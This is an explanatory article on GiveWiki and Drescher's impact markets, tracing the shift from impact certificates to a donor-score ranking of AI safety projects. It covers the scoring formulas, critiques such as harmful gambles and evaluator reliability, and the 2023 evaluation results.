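# GiveWiki and impact markets: ranking AI safety projects by their early donors

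## From impact certificates to a donor ranking, 2021 to early 2023

GiveWiki was a website that recommended AI safety projects to donors based on who had already given to them. AI safety here means work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Dawn Drescher's company, Impact Markets, ran the site in 2023. Donors registered their past gifts, evaluators judged how valuable the finished projects had been, and anyone who had backed a good project early earned a high donor score. Projects supported by high-scoring donors then rose to the top of the list. Donors without expertise could use the list to find small projects they would otherwise never have heard of.

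Drescher's plan from 2021 was a market in which investors would buy and sell claims to the credit for charitable work. The ranking came only after that plan had run into trouble.

### The small-grant gap

Before making a grant, a foundation has to evaluate the people and the idea, and smaller grants don't take proportionally less work to evaluate. If an evaluation took $5,000 of staff time, for example, that would be 0.5% of a $1 million grant but 250% of a $2,000 grant.

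*AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* (Drescher, 2023), the edited text of a conference talk, describes the effect at Open Philanthropy, a very large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff had the capacity to research grants above $1 million, and possibly those above $100,000. The total amount it gave began to fall for grants below $1 million, and the number of grants began to fall below $50,000. Meanwhile, some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000.

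A shortage of small grants does not prove a shortage of money for good small projects, because few such projects may apply, or smaller funds may pick them up. Drescher (2023) partly addresses the second possibility in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*. Drescher argues that fund managers must first win a donor's trust, which they may not manage. Donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks who allocates it, leave the winner with months of research that someone with a job may not want to do.

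Individual donors often know things that a foundation would have to pay to find out. Drescher's spectrum of donors runs from people who take well-paid jobs in order to give the money away, and can spare a few hours a year to decide where, to people who learn which projects are promising through their daily work. Drescher put the difference in relevant research time at three orders of magnitude. People who share a flat with a researcher fall in between, and know at least whether that researcher is trustworthy. Little of this knowledge reaches other donors. Someone who gives $100 to a friend's project has no particular reason to announce it, and strangers cannot tell whether the donor's judgement is worth following.

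### Impact certificates

The first solution was to let people profit from such knowledge. An impact certificate is a sellable claim to the credit for a project's good effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in *Certificates of impact* (2014), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In his scheme, a certificate's buyer should pay what, in hindsight, it would have been worth to make the project happen. *Ben Snodin's Shortform* mentions an early experiment in which Christiano and Katja Grace then tried the idea.

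Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 to write a course. She issues a certificate for the course and sells half of it to a seed investor for $10,000. A year after she writes the course, it is examined by a retroactive funder, meaning a donor or foundation that pays for results after it can see them. The funder decides it would have paid $60,000 for the course to be created and buys the whole certificate at that price, so the investor and the researcher receive $30,000 each. If the course had failed, the funder would have paid nothing and the investor would have lost $10,000. Investing therefore makes sense only if the course has at least a one in three chance of working out this well. The investor, whose own money is at stake, makes that forecast instead of the funder. An impact market is a system for bringing these parties together.

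Retroactive funding saves a foundation time, but mostly doesn't save it money. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an article on the Impact Markets blog, claims both savings. It takes a funder whose projects succeed one time in ten and says that retroactive funding would save it the money from nine grants in ten and the time for nine investigations in ten. But investors who lose nine stakes out of ten will stay in the market only if the tenth covers their losses. If each project costs $10,000, the funder would have to pay about $100,000 for the one that succeeds, which is what ten ordinary grants would have cost.

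For the market to save money, the investors must pick projects better than the foundation does, or check them more cheaply. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a grants programme from it, worked through the first possibility in *Impact Markets* (2022). He later tried out the grants programme as an impact market with the funding platform Manifund. In his example, charities each cost $1 million and succeed one time in four. A foundation funding them directly spends $4 million per success, while an investor who is right half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation buys each success from the investor at a price between the two, both benefit. The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on the assumption that the investor picks better than the foundation.

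Drescher's estimate of the benefits deserves even more caution. It multiplied guessed factors, including up to 20 times as much seed funding, up to 10 times better allocation because investors move in different social circles, and up to 5 times the talent. The result was a 60- to 11,000-fold improvement over existing funding. None of the ranges allowed a factor below one, so the model could hardly have produced a bad result. Drescher did not greatly trust the answer, and noted that some factor might actually be below one and that multiplying so many factors easily yields big numbers.

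Certificates best suited new, speculative and cheap projects whose founders the large funders did not know. They were not meant for every charity, because an investor in a project that is more than 90% likely to succeed takes on little risk for the funder and so can earn little.

### The summer 2022 contest

Drescher and two colleagues launched the first version of their platform in May 2022 and tested it with a contest for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, with themselves as the retroactive funder. They left out the seed investors for legal reasons, so the trial covered only the last step of the process, in which an author submits a finished post and a buyer pays for part of the credit.

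Their account, *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, acknowledges that the judging was improvised. They had planned to compare the posts with the Utility Function Extractor, a tool that asks a judge to compare items in pairs and derives relative values from the answers. Drescher found that the relative values came to mind first and the paired answers followed from them, which defeated the tool's purpose, and typed the values into a spreadsheet instead. The judges then put their scores on a common scale and averaged them.

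To turn scores into dollars, the judges estimated how much money and how much of their own time it would have taken to find someone and commission a post of the same quality. They based their sense of prices on the early budgets and output of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. When in doubt, they chose a lower valuation and expected authors to bargain. Every author whose post they chose to reward received an offer for 20% of the certificate at the judges' valuation, so a post valued at $2,000 would have earned its author $400. The team chose 20% because the offers would then roughly use up its planned budget of about $10,000. The posts covered topics ranging from the race to build the atomic bomb to factory capacity for plant-based meat.

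Most authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. Drescher was pleased, because authors in an earlier, smaller trial had put too high a long-run value on their work to sell at such prices.

The team was disappointed that only 3 of the 20 valid entries (15%) were newly written, as they had expected about 40%. They were fairly sure the contest had prompted those three. The other 17 posts already existed, so paying for them could not have caused anyone to write them.

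The rules explain part of this. The contest accepted posts published up to a month before it opened, and submitting an old post takes far less effort than writing a new one. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each entry had independently had a 40% chance of being new, three or fewer out of twenty would be new less than 2% of the time. Christiano foresaw in 2014 that some sellers would have done the work anyway, in which case the payment leads to nothing that would not have happened without it.

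Drescher concluded that an impact market needs seed investors for more than their cash. An author who has already finished a post, or can easily afford to write one, has no need to sell a share of it early at a low price, so one who does probably needs the money. A later funder can therefore take the sale as evidence that the work depended on early funding. Early sales also let people without savings try out an idea.

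The argument is plausible, but the contest could not test it because there were no seed investors to compare with. The argument also overlooks that a founder might sell a share early just to avoid carrying all the risk, while intending to go ahead either way, so an early sale is some evidence of need but far from proof.

### The objection about harmful gambles

On 21 June 2022, while the contest was still open, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that certificates reward people for taking risks with others' welfare. A certificate for a project that ends in disaster is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that has no effect, so its owner shares in the gains if the project succeeds but loses nothing extra if it does harm. Drescher already called this problem "distribution mismatch", and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt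 thought that Ryan Carey had probably been the first to point it out.

In an invented example, an investor pays a project's entire $10,000 cost in return for the whole certificate. The project has a 30% chance of doing $100,000 of good and a 70% chance of doing $100,000 of harm. If it does good, a retroactive funder buys the certificate for $100,000.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Investor's profit or loss |
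|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | +$100,000 | +$90,000 |
| Harm | 70% | −$100,000 | −$10,000 |
| Average | | −$40,000 | +$20,000 |

On average the project does $40,000 of harm, not counting the $10,000 spent on it, and its investor makes $20,000. The investor would make the same amount if the harm were $10 million. With these stakes, the investor profits on average whenever the chance of success is above 10%, but the world benefits, after counting the project's cost, only when the chance is above 55%.

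Alexander gave a larger-scale example of a malaria programme that would be worth $5 million if it worked but had a 25% chance of side effects that would do $100 million of damage. An investor who cared only about profit would expect $3.75 million back on $1 million and would invest.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on risks to human survival, where projects can easily backfire. A publicity campaign can put people off, and a paper can spread dangerous information or speed up competition between AI companies. They also saw a conflict of interest for anyone who builds an impact market and later sells certificates for having built it, because that person has the same lopsided incentive. They wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance, and nobody to launch a market without at least weak agreement in the effective altruism community. The contest had already accepted some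 entries about impact markets. The team would not withdraw that permission midway, but offered to exclude such entries from later rounds.

Drescher's main remedy was a rule that retroactive funders should pay for either the value a reasonable person could have expected from the project beforehand or the value it turned out to have, whichever is lower. In the example, the expected value was minus $40,000, so a funder who follows the rule pays nothing even if the project succeeds by luck, and the investor doesn't invest.

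The critics replied that funders would not apply the rule reliably, because "buy what you like" is simpler and simple rules spread. A certificate's price also depends on the most generous buyer who might ever come along, so careful funders cannot cancel out a careless one. In the example, the investor still profits on average if a successful project has more than a one in three chance of finding a buyer who ignores the rule and pays the full $100,000.

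Hindsight bias is a further difficulty, since people who know that something worked tend to think it was always likely to. Suppose an honest funder looks back on the lucky success and puts its original chances at 70% instead of 30%. The funder then judges that the project was worth $40,000 in advance and pays that much. The investor's average return is $12,000 on $10,000, so the gamble is still profitable even though the funder followed the rule.

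The team's other defence was screening. Their market was an ordinary website, so they could hide or delete any certificate or switch off the whole site at any time. They invited both critics to join a committee that would vet the entries, and they intended to stick to finished texts such as articles and papers. Screening worked at the scale of the contest. The judges spent some extra hours on one post before clearing it, and gave no award to another that they thought might do slight harm. But the contest was a mild test, with only twenty forum posts, and Drescher later conceded that screening one site would not stop someone else from copying the model for worse purposes.

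The team also argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already promise rewards for anything, and that long-running prize contests had not caused catastrophes. The critics answered that other people's ability to do harm did not justify adding to it. No large system of retroactive funding existed for work on risks to human survival, so most of the people a new market attracted would not otherwise have been seeking such rewards. A market with strict controls might also be only a first stage. In March 2022 Drescher's team had still expected to end up on a blockchain, where there might be no operator to shut the market down. And projects that happen only because a market exists are by definition ones that no traditional funder chose to support, which makes them more likely than most to be bad.

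Some commenters looked for ways to make investors pay for harm. One suggested a deposit that the investor forfeits if the project turns out badly. In the example, a deposit of about $29,000 would wipe out the average profit. But someone would have to set its size before the project starts, which requires the forecast that the market was supposed to provide. Another commenter proposed compulsory insurance, so that insurers would do the forecasting. Cover for the full $100,000 of harm would cost at least $70,000, which would end the project at once. Drescher liked this idea, but founders would have to buy the policy at the start, when few of them expect ever to sell a certificate.

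Another commenter asked why charity should meet a stricter standard than business, since shareholders also keep the profits and avoid the worst losses. One answer was that a start-up usually grows if it is useful and closes if it is not, and that the people it hurts can sue. However, a single publication or experiment can do lasting damage without growing.

Alexander reported that the critics concluded funders should take the danger into account when they buy, but the critics had said nobody could rely on that remedy. He made a good point of his own, which was that certificates were supposed to spare funders the work of prediction, and every safeguard gives some of that work back to them. He thought that spotting a possible disaster might at least be easier than predicting a success. For a large open market, though, the critics had the stronger argument.

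### Why Drescher dropped certificates

The reasons Drescher gave in the FAQ for abandoning certificates are practical and do not include the danger of harmful gambles. The FAQ is dated 6 April 2023 but uses the name GiveWiki, which the platform adopted only in October. Drescher must have edited it later, so it may not show exactly how things looked in April. In November, Drescher (2023) still described GiveWiki as "formerly Impact Markets" in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*.

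Founders were reluctant to issue certificates because they had to spell out their plans, list every contributor, and promise never to issue an overlapping certificate. Few would do all this without a strong prospect of money at the end.

The law was a second obstacle. Alexander's lawyer had told him in 2022 that certificates are unregistered securities, which people in the United States may sell to accredited investors, roughly those earning more than $200,000 a year. Alexander concluded that a market could probably operate if it screened its buyers. Drescher was more pessimistic, because helping even those investors find each other could break the rules for broker-dealers, the firms that arrange trades in securities. Settling the question for the United States alone might cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and still end in failure, and success would have opened the market only to wealthy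 investors in that one country. Drescher could find no expert on trades across borders.

Funders were also hard to find. After several months of outreach, including talks at effective altruism conferences, Drescher had interested only two, one of whom was Alexander. Both soon lost most of their money because it depended on the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Funding across the field then became scarcer, and Drescher stopped expecting the search for funders to get easier.

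The lack of funders was the most serious problem because it caused the other two. The founders' paperwork and the legal fees are worthwhile if someone will buy the certificates. Even with buyers, there would have been little trading, because most projects needed $10,000 to $100,000 to get started, and Drescher thought that even the most successful projects' certificates would almost never be worth more than $1 million to $10 million in total.

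The platform listed projects instead of certificates, and founders could describe their projects however they liked in about five minutes. Donors made ordinary donations and received nothing they could sell. They could earn a donor score and, if a funder ever put up the money, a prize for reaching the top of the ranking.

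## How GiveWiki turned past donations into recommendations, 2023

Every GiveWiki recommendation began with evaluators judging past work and expressing their judgements in project credits. Drescher summed up the steps as "Project credits → donor scores → project support". A donor's score counted towards every project they had backed, including new ones, so a project could reach the top of the list even if no evaluator had looked at it.

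Drescher modelled the process on a financial market, where investors who choose well end up with more money and therefore more influence over later prices. In Drescher's process, donors who choose well also gain influence, but they don't earn money.

### Registering a donation

Donors registered a gift by entering its date and dollar amount on the project's page. They could also name whoever had recommended the project, such as another project scout or GiveWiki itself, so that Drescher could estimate how much money people had donated because of the site and its scouts. Old gifts also counted, and Drescher imported long donation histories on request and added grants from public records.

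The site notified the charity of each entry, and the charity could veto it if it was wrong. This protected charities from false claims about their funding. It protected other users less, because a charity gains from a longer list of backers and has little reason to veto a friend's exaggeration. The veto also did not address missing donations, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

### How evaluators awarded credits

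In the April 2023 FAQ, Drescher planned a fairly modest evaluation, which founders could apply for once their project's end date had passed. For a book, the evaluators would mainly check whether it existed and whether the author had put effort into it. They would score it by asking how much they would pay to bring it into existence or, if it was harmful, to undo it.

For the round that ended in November 2023, the evaluators used two methods. They scored individual outputs, such as papers and events, for quality and impact, and they each divided an imaginary budget of 1,000 credits among whole projects in proportion to impact. There were too many outputs for the evaluators to get through, and only two received more than two evaluations, so Drescher used the credit allocations instead.

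Some evaluators might have to abstain on a project, for instance because they were too close to it. Drescher therefore averaged the credits from those who voted and multiplied the average by the total number of evaluators. If two of three evaluators gave a project 100 and 140 credits and the third abstained, the project got 3 × 120 = 360 credits instead of 240, before a final rescaling.

Drescher asked the evaluators to ignore how difficult or expensive the work had been, but to consider whether someone else would have produced an equivalent anyway. They were also supposed to credit the value that people could have expected in advance, so that a bad project would not get credit for luck. Crediting expected value is similar to Drescher's earlier remedy for harmful gambles, and is vulnerable to hindsight bias in the same way.

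But the move to a fixed budget had a drawback. An evaluator can assign a negative value to a harmful book, but Drescher's description of the 1,000 credits doesn't mention any way to take credits away from a project. If there was none, a harmful project would have scored zero, the same as a useless one, and its donors would have lost nothing by backing it, a flaw that impact certificates shared.

### The donor score

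A donor's score was a sum over all the evaluated projects that the donor had supported:

donor score = sum of (donor's share of the project's support × project credits)

The share was larger for bigger donations and for those made earlier. Only the order of donations counted, so the second donor got the same reward whether the gift came a day or a year after the first. But Drescher could only order the gifts that somebody had registered, so the fifth person to support a project could look like the first if the other four had never used the site.

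*AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* illustrates the score with two invented projects, each with three donors. Evaluators rate Antiviral Algae at 200 and Rainwater Refinement at 100. Alex gives to Antiviral Algae first, Avery gives second, and Ash gives third but donates a large amount. Ryan gives to Rainwater Refinement first, Rowan gives second, and River donates a large amount.

Drescher's 2023 posts do not give the exact formula for the shares. The table uses a made-up rule that divides each donation by its place in the order, and the dollar amounts are also invented. The rule gives 400 for Alex, 150 for Avery and 450 for Ash, or shares of 40%, 15% and 45%.

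| Donor | Project credits | Place | Donation | Share | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 200 | 3rd | $1,350 | 45% | 90 |
| Alex | 200 | 1st | $400 | 40% | 80 |
| River | 100 | 3rd | $1,350 | 45% | 45 |
| Ryan | 100 | 1st | $400 | 40% | 40 |
| Avery | 200 | 2nd | $300 | 15% | 30 |
| Rowan | 100 | 2nd | $300 | 15% | 15 |

Ash comes first and Alex second, as in Drescher's example. Ash gave more than three times as much as Alex but finishes only slightly ahead, because Alex donated earlier. If Alex had also made Ryan's donation, Alex would have 80 + 40 = 120 points and lead the ranking.

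A donor's score depends on total credits, not credits per dollar. If one donor fully funds a $10,000 project, another fully funds a $1 million project, and each project earns 200 credits, both donors score 200. When a commenter asked how to interpret the November results, Drescher gave missing cost data as one reason for ignoring costs. Drescher also argued that the second donor had already been penalized, since the same $1 million could have earned far more credits elsewhere.

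That is fair when two donors have the same budget, but the ranking included donors with very different budgets. Someone who needed a hundred times as much money to get the same result did not rank any lower, so a high score could reflect good judgement, wealth, or both.

### The lucky donor

In the FAQ, Drescher worried that a single lucky donation could put someone at the top of the ranking for years. For example, someone who made a large first donation to Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a line of research Drescher considered exceptionally valuable, would get an enormous score for having been right once. Drescher thought this was unlikely but tried out two remedies.

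One was a score that counted only the order of donations, not their size. Every project has a first donor, so being first would be less remarkable than also giving a large sum. The made-up rule from the table shows how far this helps. Suppose a lucky donor gives $50,000 to a project that later earns 2,000 credits, and four others follow with $1,000 each. Suppose also that a careful donor is the first of five equal donors to each of ten projects that earn 100 credits apiece.

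| Scoring rule | Lucky donor | Careful donor |
|---|---|---|
| Size and order | 1,950 | 438 |
| Order only | 876 | 438 |

The lucky donor loses more than half of their score but still has twice as many points as someone who was right ten times. The remaining advantage comes from the project's 2,000 credits, which the remedy does not change.

The other remedy was to count only donations from the past year. The lucky donor would then eventually drop out of the ranking. But early backers with good judgement would also drop out if their project took more than a year to finish and be evaluated, as research projects easily can. The limit would therefore have favoured gifts to quick projects, or late gifts to slow ones.

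### The support score

GiveWiki ordered projects by their support score, which depended on how large and how early each donation to the project was and on the donor's standing. Drescher did not use the donor score to measure standing, because the richest donors would then have outweighed everyone else. Drescher assumed that expertise is spread more evenly than wealth, which is extremely unequal.

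Instead, Drescher sorted the donors by score and used their reversed rank as their weight. In the example with six donors, Ash ranks first and gets a weight of 6, followed by Alex with 5, River 4, Ryan 3, Avery 2 and Rowan 1.

If Ash had funded many more projects and had a score of 9,000 instead of 90, weighting donors by score would give Ash 98% of the six donors' total weight. Weighting by reversed rank would still give Ash 6 out of 21, or 29%. This rule also limits the influence of a lucky donor, because first place is worth only one point more than second place, however large the gap in scores.

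The rule also discards real differences in skill. Alex is 35 points ahead of River and River is 5 points ahead of Ryan, but the rule reduces both gaps to one point. In a ranking of a hundred donors, the top ten would count almost equally, with weights from 100 to 91. Wealth still had some influence, since the size of a donation directly affected the support score.

As a second safeguard, Drescher left a donor out of the calculation of a project's score if that donor had more than 90% of the influence on it. That much influence usually meant that too few people had registered their donations for the score to be informative, and Drescher did not want a single donor to have so much power.

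Two new projects show the effect. Ash has an 80% share in both, Rowan has the remaining 20% of the first, and Ryan has the remaining 20% of the second. Again only for illustration, each donor's contribution to the support score is assumed to be their share multiplied by their weight.

| Other donor | Ash's contribution | Other donor's contribution | Ash's influence | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
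| Rowan (weight 1) | 4.8 | 0.2 | 96% | 0.2, without Ash |
| Ryan (weight 3) | 4.8 | 0.6 | 89% | 5.4 |

The two projects differ only in their minor donor, yet one has 27 times the support of the other. Drescher said the 90% rule probably caused a steep drop partway down the real ranking in 2023.

The rule was a sensible response to sparse data, but it worked against the site's aim of drawing attention to overlooked projects. A project with only one registered donor got no support score, even if that donor ranked first, because all of its support came from one person. In the FAQ, Drescher had promised founders that a gift from a top donor would "wash it way up" the list. Under the 90% rule, that would happen only after other donors with enough weight had registered gifts to the same project.

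Neither score showed whether a project still needed money, so users had to ask the founders. Drescher experimented with a funding goal of about $100,000 per project, beyond which further donations would earn much less, but the results changed too little to justify the extra complexity. The goal would also have given projects a reason to keep their records incomplete, because a project whose donors had registered few of their gifts would look short of money.

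### From scores to money

The scores were meant to be the first of three phases. GiveWiki's home page, *Your Crowdsourced Charity Evaluator*, advertised the site as "The AngelList for philanthropy". AngelList is a website where less experienced investors can follow experienced ones into start-ups. It had an assurance from the US securities regulator that let it match investors with companies, but Drescher did not expect to get one. Because nobody could sell the scores, they avoided the legal trouble that had contributed to the failure of certificates, but this also left GiveWiki with nothing to offer investors who wanted a profit.

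In the first phase, a foundation could reward the top donors with a budget to distribute instead of a cash prize. A foundation that disagreed with the evaluators could rate the projects itself, and Drescher would compute a separate donor ranking from its ratings.

The second phase would begin once the site had more than 100 active users a month. Top donors would receive play money, which Drescher called "impact credits" and GiveWiki also called the "Wiki Credit". They could use it to reward projects, taking over part of the evaluators' job. In the third phase, holders could sell the credits for dollars, much as companies trade voluntary carbon credits. Profit-seeking investors could then join, and governments or foundations could post standing offers to buy. Drescher hoped to register the credits with the US regulator for commodity trading but did not yet have the money to start.

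The second phase would have created a conflict of interest, because top donors would have judged projects that they or their friends had funded, and generous judgements would have raised the donors' own scores. The FAQ addresses a related worry, that someone might be good at predicting what evaluators like without sharing their values. Drescher planned to hand over power gradually and keep the original evaluators in place to step in if unscrupulous donors tried to take control. The third phase would have brought back profit-seeking investors and the danger of harmful gambles.

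### Can anyone judge alignment research?

All of this depended on the evaluators being able to recognise good work. In October 2023, an alignment researcher who worked with MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, challenged that assumption in a discussion with Drescher on the forum LessWrong. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researcher doubted that anyone understood the technical problem well enough to say which research had brought a solution closer, and thought that even two weeks of careful analysis of each project by Paul Christiano, who had proposed impact certificates, would not be reliable enough.

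Evaluators who cannot recognise the most important progress will tend to reward the progress they can recognise. The critic argued that existing funders already encouraged incremental research that reliably produced papers. Another system with the same preference would add little and would push the field further in its current direction. It could also draw people away from riskier work that might matter more.

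GiveWiki's guidance gave some support to this worry. In the FAQ, Drescher described the ideal project as a finite one that produced a book, paper or other product for evaluators to examine. Drescher warned that evaluators would undervalue whole organisations because so much of their work was out of sight or still to come.

Drescher replied that existing funders had the same limitation. Even Open Philanthropy relied on visible achievements, and nobody would give credit to someone whose great talent was introducing the right people to each other at conferences. Besides, most of the projects Drescher knew had no large funder with better judgement waiting to support them. Their founders lived on savings, small grants or help from friends. Some extra money might let them continue for a few more months, and without it they would return to jobs in industry.

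Drescher also did not think the site could distort anyone's choice of research at its current size. The average project could hope to raise less than $1,000 through it, which was barely enough to persuade founders to spend five minutes posting a proposal. Drescher expected that if the site grew, founders would make small changes, such as recording their talks or surveying participants, but keep doing the same work.

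The critic accepted part of this, and would have been surprised if such a system did more harm than good while it was small. The critic's objection was to what would happen if it grew, though most of its benefits were supposed to come from growth. The critic argued that a large system should be compared with other ways to spend the same money and effort, not with giving the applicants nothing. The critic also denied that small changes could make the most important research easy to assess. Outsiders struggle to judge such research because it tries to go beyond what anyone currently understands.

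The critic's best argument was that GiveWiki lacked the feedback of an ordinary market, where a bad investor eventually runs out of money. GiveWiki's donors guessed which research would be valuable, and evaluators later guessed which research had been valuable. If the two groups thought alike, their guesses would match and the system would appear to work even if both were wrong. The critic limited this argument to technical research and was much less pessimistic about judging other work, such as campaigns for a pause in AI development.

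Drescher was, if anything, more pessimistic than the critic about measuring impact in absolute terms, but thought the critic underestimated how much the passage of time helps. In the FAQ, Drescher divided the uncertainty about a planned book into whether the author will finish it and how much good it will do once finished. A year later, everyone can see whether the book exists. That is useful information about a new founder, and a donor who repeatedly picks people who finish their projects has a real skill. But it doesn't answer the critic's question about how much good the finished work does.

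Drescher also trusted experienced AI safety researchers to choose their own priorities, and wanted to get them funded without steering them. A good reputation on the site might even help a researcher raise money for ideas that nobody else understood yet. But that reputation would have to come from earlier work that evaluators understood, so it would help established researchers more than newcomers with strange ideas.

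The critic had the stronger argument on technical research. A high donor score meant that a donor's choices agreed with the evaluators' opinions, and Drescher recruited evaluators largely from the team's own network. Agreement within one social circle is weak evidence that either side is right. Drescher's reply is more convincing as a defence of a small site that helps people stay in the field, although the claim that they would otherwise have left was based on Drescher's impression of the projects, not data about what unfunded applicants went on to do.

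## What the 2023 rankings showed and who used them

### Stated budgets and actual gifts

GiveWiki had no money of its own to hand out, so founders had a reason to sign up only if donors were paying attention. Drescher asked donors to give their name, email address and approximate annual giving budget in a one-minute form, and published the combined budget. *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023) put this total at about $200,000 on 17 May 2023. These donors had promised nothing and could still give all of it elsewhere. Greg Colbourn firmly committed a further $50,000 to projects working towards a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

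| 2023 | Donors | Stated budgets | 10% of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | not published | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Early October | 38 | $391,000 | $39,100 |
| Late October | about 50 | $614,401 | $61,440 |
| December | over 50 | over $700,000 | over $70,000 |

The last column is included because the GiveWiki team guessed, in *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki*, that only about 10% of these donors would really change their giving in response to the site. The team advised project scouts to act as if they sat on a committee with $60,000 to allocate. Only 14 users wanted to influence the recommendations at the time, so each would have directed about $4,400 on average. Registering a few years of donations took no more than half an hour, so it was a good use of a scout's time.

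The site had much less to offer founders. It listed 46 projects in early October, so an even split of the $39,100 in stated budgets would have given each $850. By November it listed 106 projects, and $70,000 would have given each about $660. Drescher, however, thought the top projects might get $10,000 or more while those at the bottom would probably get nothing.

Nobody had data to support the 10%, although donors could have supplied some when they registered their gifts. One reader of *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* wanted to hear about the projects funded so far. But Drescher's 2023 posts don't give the total amount of money GiveWiki moved or mention any gift that the ranking prompted.

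Colbourn's commitment is the closest thing to a sum traceable to GiveWiki. Drescher said Colbourn was one of the site's biggest donors and was using it to look for projects that pushed for a pause in AI development. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Colbourn reported that he had given more than $150,000 to such work since spring 2023, mostly as seed money for individuals and for projects too new to have a formal organisation. GiveWiki was built for recipients like these. However, Colbourn's post does not mention GiveWiki, and he was already in touch with some early efforts when he made his commitment in May, so he might have made the same gifts without the site.

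### The third evaluation round

The two earlier evaluation rounds had been small enough for three people to settle in a call. For the round that ended in November, Drescher recruited ten evaluators, and three members of the team were available to help. Some of the ten never found time to take part, but Drescher published all ten names so that readers could not easily work out who had said what.

The evaluators considered projects that had signed up, were accepting donations and had small budgets (at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, by Drescher's rough estimate). They looked mainly at work from 2023.

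They began by scoring single outputs. People use scales differently, so Drescher adjusted each evaluator's scores according to how they had rated the same video from The Inside View, a channel about AI risk. After eight weeks, only ten outputs had received more than one evaluation.

Two organisations were far ahead on these scores. AI Safety Support helps people enter the field, and AI Safety Events runs gatherings for researchers. But each lead depended on one or two people. One evaluator estimated that a social evening at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, had done about 300 times as much good as the reference video. The estimate relied on an existing model of the value of such events. Drescher suspected the optimizer's curse. The highest of many uncertain estimates is probably too high, because an error in its favour has usually helped it come first.

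Drescher therefore relied on the project credits. The table shows them next to the support scores from the same November post, which listed 18 projects with support above 200.

| Project | Project credits | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1,768 | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 1,457 | not listed |
| Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | 842 | over 200 |
| AI Safety Support | 695 | 212 |
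| Center for the Study of Existential Risk | 607 | not listed |
| Rational Animations | 601 | 212 |
| Campaign for AI Safety | 579 | not listed |
| AI X-risk Research Podcast | 566 | not listed |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 490 | 213 |
| Pour Demain | 481 | over 200 |
| Alignment Jam | 476 | over 200 |
| The Inside View | 466 | not listed |
| EffiSciences | 415 | not listed |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | 397 | over 200 |
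| Modeling Cooperation | 233 | not listed |
| QACI | 158 | not listed |
| AI Objectives Institute | 151 | not listed |
| Virtual AI Safety Unconference | 142 | not listed |
| Alignment Plans | 131 | not listed |
| AI Safety Ideas | 105 | not listed |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 | over 200 |

FAR AI (a technical research non-profit) and AI Safety Events together received 30% of the credits. A commenter asked whether this meant the two had done similar amounts of good for AI safety over the past year. Drescher said it did, except that the events dated from 2022 because the organisers had taken a break in early 2023.

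I would not put much weight on that comparison, or on most of the gaps in the table.

The Inside View's whole channel received about a third as many credits as AI Safety Events, although one evaluator had rated a single social evening at 300 times the value of one of the channel's videos. Both judgements could be right, since the channel has many videos, but they suggest very different gaps between the two projects. The optimizer's curse may also have distorted the credits, and Drescher did not publish how many evaluators voted on each project.

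FAR AI finished first, but evaluators expressed doubts about two of its papers in their comments. One was excited about a paper on training language models with human preferences, but thought it might add little to what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have published anyway. An evaluator also worried that another paper, on improving the code that models write, might have done harm by making AI more capable.

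The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (the EA Hotel) came third even though one evaluator found its direct outputs unimpressive. Its indirect benefits seemed "really good" but hard to measure. An evaluator also reported being more productive because the hotel offered a place to live if no job turned up. Evaluators could evidently reward work that left little to inspect, though Drescher had feared they would not. They could do so in this case because one of them had benefited personally, which would be true of few projects.

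Evaluators could rely on reputation when they lacked evidence. One could not find a successful project that clearly owed its existence to AI Safety Ideas, a website that collected research ideas, but suspected that there had been some, "otherwise Esben wouldn't have worked on the site". Another evaluator thought QACI, a highly mathematical alignment proposal, was very unlikely to work but would matter greatly if it did. QACI finished sixteenth with 158 credits, so the evaluators gave long shots some weight, though not much.

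### The November and December lists

Credits affected the rankings only through donor scores, so a project could be recommended without having any. Nine of the 18 projects with support above 200 had received none in this round, including the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made the list even though the evaluators ranked it last. AI Safety Events had 15 times as many credits but missed the list because too few of its donors had registered their gifts.

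*The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023), published on 7 December, gave the year's final recommendations. FAR AI ranked first, followed by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that works on international cooperation, and the Alignment Research Center. The ranking used gifts from 220 donors to 88 projects, but only 33 projects had a support score above zero after rounding. Drescher warned that a low score was often undeserved.

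The drop from 106 projects in November to 88 in December probably reflects a change in what was counted rather than projects leaving. The first total covered projects that were publicly visible and raising money, and the second covered projects with recorded donations. A new project without a registered donor was therefore included only in the first. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had a support score of 208 but was included only in the second because the site hid it by default. Drescher told a reader that the team had found no page where Lightcone asked for donations. He never reconciled the two totals. If neither changed much between the posts, at least 18 of the listed projects had no recorded donations.

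The top 22 projects had scores between 186 and 213. Drescher thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first, and found this plausible because AI safety is so uncertain that large differences would have been suspicious. But the evaluators had seen large differences, giving their first choice 18 times as many credits as their last. Weighting donors by rank may have caused much of the closeness in scores.

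### Whether the list found overlooked projects

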